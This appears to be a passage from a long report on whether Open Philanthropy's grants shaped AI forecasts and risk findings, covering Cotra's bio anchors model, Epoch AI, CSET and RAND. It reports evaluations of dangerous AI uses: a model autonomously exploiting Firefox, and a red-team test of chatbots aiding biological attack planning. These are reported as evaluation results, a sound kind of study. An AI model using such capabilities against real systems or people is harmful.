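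Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mostly on one paper, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress than this because researchers could aim directly at a narrow test like AlexNet's but not yet at transformative AI. Even 68% would have been far too low, and her adjustment went in the wrong direction. Later research found that progress is fastest on the hardest tasks, where more room for improvement remains.

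Cotra is unlikely to have slanted the forecast deliberately, though a funder that favoured reassurance might have encouraged a choice like this. She pointed out the adjustment, said that many readers would want to change it, and gave them a spreadsheet to do so, which several did. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, the researcher Marius Hobbhahn used other inputs and found that transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hobbhahn also thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values instead of ranges for some of the most important growth rates.

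When Crox put Epoch's growth figures into Davidson's version of the model, the median was 2030. This shows that the bad inputs were enough to cause the error, but not that the method can predict the future, because the new inputs were chosen with five years of hindsight. Other inputs make the date later. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the superforecasters' figures for hardware costs, spending and algorithms move the median in Cotra's model from 2050 to about 2090. The date therefore depends on the user's judgement about the inputs. The model's advantage over a hunch is that other people can later check each input, which is how Crox could find where Cotra went wrong.

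### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

Yudkowsky thought the approach was unsound, whatever numbers went into it. In a 2021 dialogue, which Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky has an imaginary Open Philanthropy defend its median of 2050. He replies that people keep making estimates of this kind from biology: "It's never worked. It's never going to work." He also cites the writer Charles Platt's old observation that forecasters always seem to place human-level AI about 30 years away, which is where Cotra had put it.

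He mainly argued that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the amount a brain needs is almost no guide to the amount an AI system needs. He also expected researchers to discover fundamentally new methods long before 2050, which would make any calculation based on current methods irrelevant.

So far events have supported Yudkowsky's conclusion better than his reasons. Timelines turned out to be shorter than Cotra's, but Astral Codex Ten finds no new method of the kind Yudkowsky described. AI has improved fairly smoothly with more compute, as Cotra assumed. Platt's pattern did not hold for the funder's staff either, since Cotra's median was 30 years away in 2020 and 18 in 2022.

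The argument about brains is harder to dismiss. In the 2025 discussion, Shah defended the model as flawed but better than any other way to forecast timelines, but he accepted that one of its assumptions is weakly supported. The model assumes that nature's designs are better or worse than human ones by roughly the same margin in different fields, so that the margin for, say, eyes and cameras is a guide to the margin for brains and computers. Shah said the evidence for this was an eight-page document, and that he would want more comparisons and a theory of why the pattern should hold.

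Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* gave a more modest defence of the model. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but valued the model for setting rough limits on the date. The model is more convincing when used this way. If even a wasteful method, such as repeating all the computation of evolution, might become affordable this century, it is hard to be confident that transformative AI is hundreds of years away. But this argument gives no reason to think the date is as late as 2050.

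### Whether the timelines were long

Cotra's timeline was slightly shorter than that of AI researchers in general. Researchers who answered a large survey in 2016 gave, on average, a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, or by about 2061. That is a more demanding milestone than Cotra's, so the two forecasts may have been close. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in 2022 gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060.

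Cotra's timeline was longer than those of the people most worried about AI. In 2017, the middle estimate among Toby Ord's colleagues at Oxford was 2034, and Daniel Kokotajlo got about 2030 from Cotra's spreadsheet. Kokotajlo still called her report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines, and compared it to a proper climate model in a field where others just extended a line on a graph. One commenter in the 2025 discussion recalled footnotes in her report saying that advisers she respected expected AI sooner. Her forecast fell between those of the wider field and the funder's most worried associates, roughly as one would expect if she listened to both. Davidson's 2021 median, some time after 2100, was far later than either group's.

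Both forecasts look long now. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten described a debate in which most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The later dates came mainly from people who expected current methods to fail. AI systems were then close to completing tasks that take a person a full day. A few informed people still give dates near Cotra's. In December 2025, one commenter gave a median of about 2045 for transformative AI as Cotra had defined it, and thought 2050 was still reasonable.

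### Why a long median did not mean low urgency

Karnofsky's 2016 case for making AI a major priority rested partly on his 10% estimate, and he gave no median. He later wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that a 10–50% chance by 2036 "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action" and seemed a bold bet compared with what most people believed. Cotra's report did not weaken that case, because it also gave a chance of over 10% by 2036. Open Philanthropy could therefore publish a median of 2050 without changing its spending.

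Her report is therefore not an example of a finding the funder would have preferred to suppress. Davidson's 2021 report is a better example. Davidson picked 2036 so that readers could compare his estimate with Karnofsky's, and his 8% probability was slightly below the one that had justified the AI programme. His stricter definition of AI may explain the difference. But an employee had tested the founder's most important number by a method that could have made it look much too high, and Open Philanthropy published the result.

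## Epoch AI's studies of trends and limits

Epoch AI produced the data that revealed the errors in Cotra's forecast. It gets almost all its donations from Open Philanthropy, which employed her. Several of Epoch's findings cast doubt on rapid AI progress, but more of its work describes fast growth. Its finding that the supply of chips is growing more slowly has held up so far, but warnings that AI's abilities would soon improve more slowly have not.

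### Who pays for Epoch

Epoch started in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $1,960,000 that June, the only funding Epoch named in its account of its first year. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the donations of $70,000 or more received since then. The table adds up the amounts.

| Period | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Other listed donors | Funder's share |
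|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2024 | $13.2 million | $0.2 million | 99% |
| 2025 | $8.6 million | $1.4 million | 86% |
| 2026, to October | $26.1 million | $0.6 million | 98% |
| Total | $47.8 million | $2.2 million | 96% |

The funder's share dipped in 2025, when Jaan Tallinn and a few other individuals gave money, and rose again in 2026. The largest entry, $22,732,096 in October 2026, is almost exactly a third of the three-year, $68 million renewal, so it is probably the first of three yearly payments. It is also more than four times the $5 million that Epoch spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026).

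The yearly split is slightly uncertain because Epoch AI dates a $4,132,488 grant to April 2024, while Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates it to February 2025. If the later date is right, the funder's share for 2025 was 90%.

Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied over half of the money from other donors, and both also fund AI safety work, so more donors would not necessarily bring a wider range of opinion.

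Epoch also earns money from clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the EU's AI Office and the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. It doesn't publish what they pay, so outsiders can't calculate the funder's share of its total income. In 2025, Epoch raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators. The funder's awards for that year come to roughly 83% of that amount, if both documents assign grants to the same years.

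These clients complicate the argument about funder bias, because AI companies and their investors gain when people expect AI to keep improving, so any pressure from them would probably favour forecasts of rapid progress. Epoch AI also invests some of its own money in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that the gains would let it do more when its work matters most. It says that it asks before each partnership whether it will have full editorial independence, and that it does not lobby or recommend policies.

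Epoch also has personal ties to the funder. Cotra and Davidson held two of the four seats on Epoch's board in January 2026. Such ties could spread a shared outlook without anyone asking for a particular result. But the funder also needs Epoch's numbers to be right. Luke Muehlhauser told Epoch that timelines were a "key crux" for Coefficient Giving's AI grants, and that its staff often used inputs from Epoch's reports when updating their timelines.

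### Limits on data, power and money

Epoch publishes reports and short data analyses as an organisation, but the essays in its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, are the opinions of individual authors, some of them guests. In 2025 it published 14 reports and papers, 38 data analyses and 40 newsletter issues, so much of what people call "Epoch's view" may be the opinion of one author.

Epoch's first well-known warning was about training data. In October 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues compared the growth of language models' training sets with the supply of text and concluded that developers would probably run out of high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026. They revised the estimate in 2024, partly because other research had shown that carefully filtered web pages work about as well as such text and that models can learn from the same text several times. They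 put the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

The wide range for the stock gives a fairly narrow range of dates because training sets grow so quickly. Suppose a developer trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and its training sets grow 2.5-fold a year. It would need 100 trillion tokens after about two years, 300 trillion after a little over three, and 1,000 trillion after about four and a half. A tenfold difference in the stock therefore moves the date by only about two and a half years.

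Villalobos and colleagues thought that AI-generated text, other kinds of data and more efficient learning might all help progress continue if developers ran out of human-written text. In January 2026, Epoch AI was still seeking money to study whether a shortage of data would hold back AI development.

Six months after the 2022 study, Open Philanthropy awarded Epoch $6.9 million, more than three times its first grant. It evidently did not punish Epoch for a finding that implied slower progress, though it had no obvious reason to dislike that finding.

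In 2024, Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, and several colleagues considered whether developers could keep increasing the computing power used to train AI systems until 2030. They calculated the largest training run possible under each of four constraints: electricity, chip production, data, and the delays as information passes between chips. Electricity was the tightest constraint, followed by chip production. Even so, they judged that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030.

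*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 machines, reported that the compute behind the most notable AI models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, 10,000-fold growth takes about six and a half years. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the constraints would allow the trend to continue almost to 2030. The 2024 study's main conclusion was that the limits to scaling were still far off, though a reader who remembers only its topic could easily mistake it for a sceptical study.

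Developers may run short of money before electricity. A June 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which build much of the world's computing capacity, were on course to spend more on capital projects than their operations brought in. Their combined spending would exceed their combined cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026 if the trend held. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings to continue at the same pace. But an August essay in Epoch AI's newsletter used Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

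### Two signed essays

Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a problem many times and developers reward the successful attempts. Josh You's 2025 newsletter essay *How far can reasoning models scale?* discusses how long developers could keep expanding this training. According to Epoch AI's summary, OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies said in early 2025 that they could keep up their pace for at most one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure.

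The reason is that a new kind of training can grow very fast only while it is small. Suppose it uses 1% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold every six months, or a hundredfold a year, while the company's total grows fourfold a year. Its share then grows 25-fold a year and reaches 100% after about 17 months. After that, the new training can't grow faster than the total. According to the summary, the exceptional growth in AI's abilities during 2024 and 2025 "could soon slow down".

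Ege Erdil made a much broader argument for slow progress in the same newsletter in 2025. Erdil, a former Epoch researcher and co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, thought AI able to take over most human work was probably decades away. He argued that AI does best on tasks that are easy to score and much worse on things people find easy, such as keeping a long project on track. He also doubted that AI systems could greatly accelerate AI research by themselves, because researchers need computing power for experiments as well as ideas.

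In its review of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI contrasts Erdil with Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031. The two could agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because Erdil thinks the scores are a poor measure of how close it is. High scores alone are therefore weak evidence against his argument. It would be stronger evidence if AI were doing whole jobs or customers were paying far more for it.

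Neither essay is an official Epoch finding. Erdil's shows that Epoch was willing to publish a long timeline under its own name, even though it depended heavily on a funder worried about AI. It doesn't show that Epoch as a whole expected AI to take that long.

### The slowdown in chip growth

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, October 2026) is the clearest result from Epoch as an organisation that tempers expectations of rapid AI progress. It estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

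Manufacturers don't publish most of these numbers, so Epoch AI infers them. For Nvidia, the largest supplier, it divides the company's reported revenue among its chips using estimated prices. It then converts each chip into "H100 equivalents", a unit named after the Nvidia chip most common in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7, for example, can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100s.

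Nvidia's accounts provide a rough check. Its revenue from data-centre computing products rose from $11.3 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after, growing about 3.4-fold and then 2.6-fold. Revenue is an imperfect measure of computing power because newer chips do more per dollar, but its growth also slowed.

The estimate covers only new chips, and growth of 2.5-fold a year is still very fast. If the industry adds 100 units of computing power in one year, it adds 250 the next and 625 the year after. At the 2023 rate, it would add 600 and then 3,600. Epoch AI found some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change was not statistically significant. Any slowdown may only have been a lull before a new generation of chips, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next model, Rubin, in the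 quarter that ended in July.

Slower growth in chip supply does not immediately affect the leading developers. Epoch AI points out that most of the world's AI compute goes to other users, so OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand faster than the world's supply by taking a larger share. They can't do this indefinitely. If one company has 10% of the world's AI compute and grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, its share reaches half in about three and a half years. It would soon have to slow to roughly the pace of the whole industry, unless the industry built faster. With AI capital spending already close to $1 trillion a year, Epoch thinks building faster would require dramatic changes in the economy.

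### Findings of rapid progress

In its 2025 report *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI extended current trends in compute, power and data to the end of the decade. Epoch AI says it examined the possible bottlenecks and found that each could probably be overcome. Google DeepMind commissioned the report and had a commercial interest in that conclusion. But Sevilla and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2024, so DeepMind's funding is unlikely to explain it.

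Epoch's measurements of existing systems also suggest that AI's abilities are growing faster. Its Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the index had risen faster since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 points, which beat the previous record of 169 and was above even this faster trend. Bogaart and colleagues cautioned that Fable's score was only one data point.

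In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five benchmarks at different dates over three years. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to a roughly 13-fold fall in a year.

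Costs fell 7–10-fold a year on the game-based tests and 16–19-fold on mathematics. They fell fastest just after AI first reached a score, by 75-fold a year, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. One possible reason is that a company can charge extra until competitors catch up. Roodman and Bye regard their numbers as reasonably representative but not exact. One reader objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy from investors.

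In *The Price of Intelligence*, a study from outside Epoch, Zhu (2026) found a much slower fall in prices. Zhu built a quality-adjusted price index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half, compared with about 2.6 log points for Epoch's 13-fold fall. Zhu also found that the price of each completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price of a token fell.

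Both studies may be right, because Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest way to get the same score, while Zhu compared prices across the whole market. Customers who keep switching to newer models that do more work on each task may not see their bills fall, even though last year's results have become very cheap. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Excluding benchmarks whose questions models may have seen in training moved it by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds the size of the whole decline. Epoch's estimate uses only five benchmarks, so it could be similarly sensitive.

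Some of Epoch's findings are alarming. Its researchers tested whether GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, could turn published security fixes into attacks on people who had not yet installed them. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the model broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome.

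### Whether Epoch's output is mostly sceptical

Calling Epoch's work "often deflationary" would be an exaggeration. The ten most recent analyses in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in late November 2026 make a small but useful sample, because nobody chose them to prove a point. Five describe rapid growth or adoption:

- The capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold in a year.
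- Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, doubled the computing power it shipped between one quarter and the next.
- The share of new mathematics papers that acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August.
- Biologists acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools.
- OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

Two of the ten temper claims about AI. One is the estimate of chip growth, though even its title emphasises the doubling. The other is a pair of polls, in June and September, that found no detectable rise in the share of American adults affected by cyber incidents since the release of Claude Fable 5. The remaining three concern smuggled chips, the gap between open and closed models, and a model that led in mathematics but not in software engineering. Other readers might classify one or two differently,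 but they would be unlikely to classify most of the ten as sceptical.

The polls and the Firefox experiment came out about five weeks apart. Their results are compatible because the polls measured harm that people had already suffered, while the experiment measured what an attacker could do. A group would have had little reason to pay for the polls if it wanted only to frighten people, and could have left out the experiment if it wanted only to reassure them.

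Essays in the newsletter vary just as much. In an October 2026 essay listed by Epoch AI, David Owen and Lynette Bye answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research. A week earlier, Bye and Jason Li wrote that hundreds of millions of AI agents were coming and asked whether there would be enough work for them.

### How the cautious claims have fared

The finding on chips has the best record, though it is only weeks old and describes the past. A later analysis makes it less important for predicting what AI will be able to do. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 by the usual measure of peak speed, but Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew much faster. Peak speed leaves out some of what makes newer chips better at running agents, so someone who saw only the slowdown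 in chip growth would have underestimated how many agents the industry could run.

Data-centre construction has not yet reached a hard physical limit either. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth of about 3.3-fold a year, faster than that of the computing power of new chips.

The data shortage has not visibly slowed AI progress. The 2022 study forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026, but Epoch's own index shows progress speeding up from late 2024. Either the supply lasted longer than forecast or developers found other ways to improve their models. It is too early to judge the revised forecast, which runs to 2032.

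The warning about reasoning models looks worse. By November 2026, about a year and a half after the companies gave their estimate of one or two years, improvement in AI's abilities had not slowed. Growth in reinforcement learning may well have slowed as predicted, but the companies do not publish enough for outsiders to tell. If it did slow, other improvements made up for it.

Erdil's argument is harder to test. The best evidence so far comes from a review of 421 people's forecasts for 2025, which Epoch AI wrote with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and worried about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion, about 4.8 times the revenue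 a year earlier. Many respondents had assumed it would only double or triple.

Revenue is a better test of Erdil's position than benchmark scores, because customers are less likely to pay for abilities they can't use. Even a group that expected rapid progress underestimated revenue by nearly half, which counts against the idea that AI's economic effects would lag far behind its benchmark scores. But $30 billion is a tiny fraction of what the world spends on labour, and revenue can grow fast for a few years even if AI is still a long way from being able to do everything.

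The respondents were also too cautious in forecasting danger. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' potential to help with biological, chemical and similar weapons from medium to high, which it did. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

People with longer timelines did slightly better on the benchmark questions than people who expected human-level machines by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. As in the XPT, short-term accuracy gave little indication of whose long-range forecast was right.

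## CSET's national-security research

Open Philanthropy gave about $102 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that mostly studies subjects such as computer chips, immigration and the Chinese military. All of it came from the funder's programme on risks from advanced AI, and it makes up over a fifth of the roughly $450 million that the programme had recorded before the funder changed its name. The programme therefore funded more than research on catastrophe, though most of CSET's work does not estimate AI risk.

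### Funding and leadership

Open Philanthropy launched CSET in January 2019 with $55 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It added $8 million in January 2021. A further $38,920,000 over three years followed that August, which Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records as general support. CSET announced this last increase as $42 million, and neither organisation explains the $3 million difference. CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million.

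CSET's *Funding Policy* groups donors into bands by how much they have given. Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the top band, above $10 million. Google.org, the Musk Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and three others each gave between $1 million and $10 million. Based on the lowest and highest amounts the bands allow, Open Philanthropy gave between 60% and 93% of the total. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists no gift from Open Philanthropy in 2025, the last year that the earlier grants covered. If Open Philanthropy has stopped funding CSET, the topics CSET chooses over the next few years will help show whether that funding influenced its earlier choices.

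CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. Open Philanthropy thought Matheny unusually attentive to the risks of new technology, and wrote in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Dewey Murdick had replaced him by the time CSET announced the August 2021 grant, so Open Philanthropy evidently reconsidered and decided to continue its support.

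Helen Toner, a former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, took over from Murdick in September 2025. CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* describes her as a driving force behind the center's strategy and research agenda since 2019. The new director of analysis, Cara LaPointe, came from the US Department of the Navy, according to HSToday's *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role*.

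### Who sets the agenda

CSET says it chooses its research topics from policymakers' questions and its staff's ideas. Murdick said in 2021 that Open Philanthropy's money let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term projects. General support usually gives grantees this freedom.

Open Philanthropy had a say in CSET's overall purpose. In The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, CSET's director of operations said the funder could trust the centre to pursue the mission stated in the grant agreement. Open Philanthropy also may not have needed to suggest topics, because one of the people shaping CSET's agenda was a former Open Philanthropy employee who knew the funder's views well.

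CSET requires its staff to disclose outside interests that overlap with their work. It keeps a register of these interests, reviews it twice a year and can take people off a project. These rules are sensible, but they cover individual employees' conflicts, not the centre's dependence on one donor. The register is internal, so outsiders can't check it.

### What CSET publishes

By 2021, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts more than 80 pieces of analysis in 2024, plus dozens of translations. Its four most widely read pieces explained how language models work, how a US Army corps adopted AI, how Chinese experts view AI warfare, and how Huawei's AI chips tested US export controls, and none was about a catastrophe caused by AI.

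Chips were one of CSET's early specialities. *Why AI Chips Matter* accompanied an April 2020 technical report by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, and later work tracked China's attempts to make its own chips. In its research on talent, CSET used 513 million LinkedIn profiles to build a dataset of cybersecurity workers, and studied which degrees the government should count as scientific or technical for immigration purposes.

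Some of CSET's work on China is sceptical about the threat. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* found significant technological obstacles to Beijing's plans for military AI. On disinformation, the researcher Josh Goldstein told NPR in 2024 that many Facebook pages posting AI-generated pictures were probably just trying to attract attention, though some might turn to scams or politics later. He offered this as a comment rather than a research finding.

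CSET also helps the US military use AI more effectively. Its *Outpaced* (August 2026) recommends ways to speed up the security approvals that slow the delivery of new technology to soldiers.

### The forecast that computing growth would slow

The CSET paper that comes closest to reporting low risk or long timelines is *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), which is about the pace of AI development. It examines how long developers could keep increasing the computing power used to train the largest models. OpenAI researchers had found in 2018 that this computing power was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year.

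Lohn and Musser estimated the cost of following this trend from what Google charged to rent its AI chips. They measured computation in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work done in a day by a computer that performs a thousand trillion calculations a second, and it cost about $450. The trend implied that by the end of 2021 a model would need just over a million petaFLOPS-days, which would cost more than $450 million. They then asked when the cost of training a single model would exceed some famous large expenses.

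| Comparison | Cost | When one model would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a laser fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, at the same share of GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| A year of US GDP | About $26 trillion | June 2026 |

The last date is easy to check. US GDP is about 58,000 times $450 million, or just under 16 doublings. At 3.4 months per doubling, growing that much takes about four and a half years.

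If the price of computing halved every two years, the date would move only from June 2026 to May 2027, because the amount of computing required would double seven times every time the price halved.

Lohn and Musser projected that chips would run out even sooner. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, and that by December 2025 training one model would take every such chip in the world, running for three years. Even if the supply were ten times larger than they estimated, the shortage would come only a year later. They also thought developers would struggle to coordinate so many chips. Each copy of Megatron-Turing, a large language model from 2021, already had to be split across 280 chips.

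"AI and Compute" concluded that the rapid growth in computing power used to train the largest AI models would break from its trend within two or three years, if it had not already. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days in 2020, when the trend predicted 20,000. But the paper predicted that computing would keep growing at a slower rate and that AI would keep improving. It advised the government to put more effort into attracting and training researchers, instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power.

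They were right that the trend would slow. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days. If the old trend had continued, the largest run would have used more than 5 billion petaFLOPS-days by the time Grok 4 came out in mid-2025, about 900 times as much. The most expensive known training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, so nobody is known to have spent as much on one model as physicists spent on finding the Higgs boson.

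The paper was less accurate about what the slower growth would mean. Lohn and Musser thought better algorithms and hardware were unlikely to make up for it fully. But Epoch's index of AI capabilities has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Spending on computing has also remained central. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that America's biggest technology companies will spend $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. That is about 2% of GDP, close to the Apollo programme's 2.2%, though it pays for all their clusters, not just one model.

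Lohn returned to the subject in *Scaling AI* (December 2023), expecting larger investments to keep improving AI, but with sharply diminishing returns. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* added that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. That now looks premature, and the 2022 paper's concern about chips has held up better. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that studies defence, reported that AI companies wanted computing power faster than suppliers could provide it, and that chip manufacturing was becoming the limit.

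The 2022 paper is only loosely an Open Philanthropy product. Lohn and Musser worked in CSET's CyberAI programme, which received a separate $2 million grant from the Hewlett Foundation over two years from November 2019 (Hewlett Foundation, *Georgetown University*). The paper also doesn't address whether AI is dangerous.

### Accidents and automated research

CSET has also published warnings. In a 2021 brief on AI accidents, it argued that malfunctions will become more damaging as more people and organisations rely on machine learning. According to CSET's page listing director Helen Toner's work, the brief draws on trends already seen in newly deployed AI systems and in older technologies. CSET published the brief alongside a series of introductions to "AI safety", which it treats as the study of why machine-learning systems behave in unintended ways and how to prevent this.

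Officials can accept this warning much more easily than Carlsmith's about power-seeking AI, because it starts from the familiar fact that machines fail. It is also close to what Open Philanthropy said it was funding. On its 2019 grant page, Open Philanthropy listed accidents among the most important potential risks from advanced AI and said policymakers should take them more seriously.

A more recent report, *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), concerns AI companies that use their own systems to speed up research. Each generation of AI then helps build the next, a feedback loop like the one in Davidson's 2023 model. The report came out of a private workshop in summer 2025, where experts disagreed strongly. CSET set out where they agreed, where they really differed and what data might settle the matter. Its decision to include experts who doubted that the feedback would be explosive suggests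 that it was not only trying to alarm people.

### Chinese military contracts

CSET's most prominent report of 2025, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, was published in September and dealt with a different danger. Researchers examined nearly 3,000 contracts that the Chinese military had awarded for AI-related goods and services, to see which companies and institutions were winning them. They found newer suppliers alongside the traditional state-owned arms makers, which suggested that the military was drawing on China's commercial technology industry.

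CSET researchers Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick wrote in Foreign Policy that this cooperation was now "a reality" and that the United States had to adapt its policies to it. The chairman of the House committee on China spoke at a conference based partly on the report, and CSET says the findings informed congressional oversight of chip exports. Contract records are good evidence of what an army is trying to buy and from whom, but weaker evidence of how well the purchases work, which was the subject of Bresnick's earlier and more sceptical report.

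The alarming claims in the 2025 report are about China, so it would be misleading to count the report as either a warning of AI catastrophe or reassurance about it.

### Whether the money bought influence

A critic can accept that CSET's research is mostly conventional and still think Open Philanthropy was buying influence. On this view, CSET earns officials' trust with careful reports on chips and visas, and those officials will then listen when the same researchers warn about advanced AI. This could work without CSET publishing anything false or even alarming.

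Open Philanthropy wanted policymakers to share its concern about accidents and arms races, and its goals for CSET included preparing staff for "key roles within the policy community". By 2021 former CSET staff were working at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. The Biden White House hired Ben Buchanan, a member of CSET's founding team. In later reporting on AI fellows in Washington, Politico described a similar route from Open Philanthropy's grantees into government. CSET also funds AI safety research through its own grants programme, and in 2026 it planned to do more on the risks of the most advanced systems.

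The best evidence of CSET's independence from its funder is its record. In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that national-security officials were too focused on technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. CSET has since held a symposium called *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*, advised the Pentagon on adopting AI and urged a stronger response to China. Much of this could easily encourage the kind of race that Open Philanthropy feared. But most of these examples came after Open Philanthropy's last listed grant, so they are better evidence that CSET follows its own judgement than that Open Philanthropy would have funded such work again.

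Open Philanthropy also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and cause harmful regulation. That concern is hard to reconcile with a plan to frighten US lawmakers into passing new laws, though the funder may have changed its mind since. In 2024, CSET's governance researchers were showing agencies how to address AI safety under existing laws.

The critics are right that Open Philanthropy hoped to influence policy through CSET, since it said so when it announced the grant. They have much less evidence that this aim changed CSET's findings. A good test would be to check whether CSET's reports on AI accidents described the same risks as more serious than reports from similar think tanks with other donors did.

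Open Philanthropy's defenders can also misuse CSET's papers. Suppose eight of ten funded studies of AI risk reach alarming conclusions. If a defender adds 80 CSET papers on chips, visas and military purchasing and counts them all as "not alarming", the alarming share falls from 80% to 9%, although nobody has learned anything new about how funded researchers judge the risk.

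## Other funded studies with low or null results

A study is evidence about Open Philanthropy's influence only if a grant page or the study's own acknowledgements show that it funded the work. Without that requirement, a defender of Open Philanthropy can pad the list of low results with studies that other donors paid for. Six more bodies of work are candidates, but only RAND's 2024 experiment on planning biological attacks has both a low result and a documented link to Open Philanthropy. That link is general support for RAND rather than a grant for the experiment.

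### RAND's experiment on biological attacks

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested whether people planned an attack better with a chatbot and the internet than with the internet alone. The main comparison involved 12 teams of three researchers, who played the attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had a chatbot, each a different one. Teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

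Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biological and operational feasibility. Because an attack needs both parts to work, the overall score was the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product). A plan with a 9 and a 1 would get 3, while an ordinary average would give 5.

Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. If chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan scored in the range the specialists considered satisfactory.

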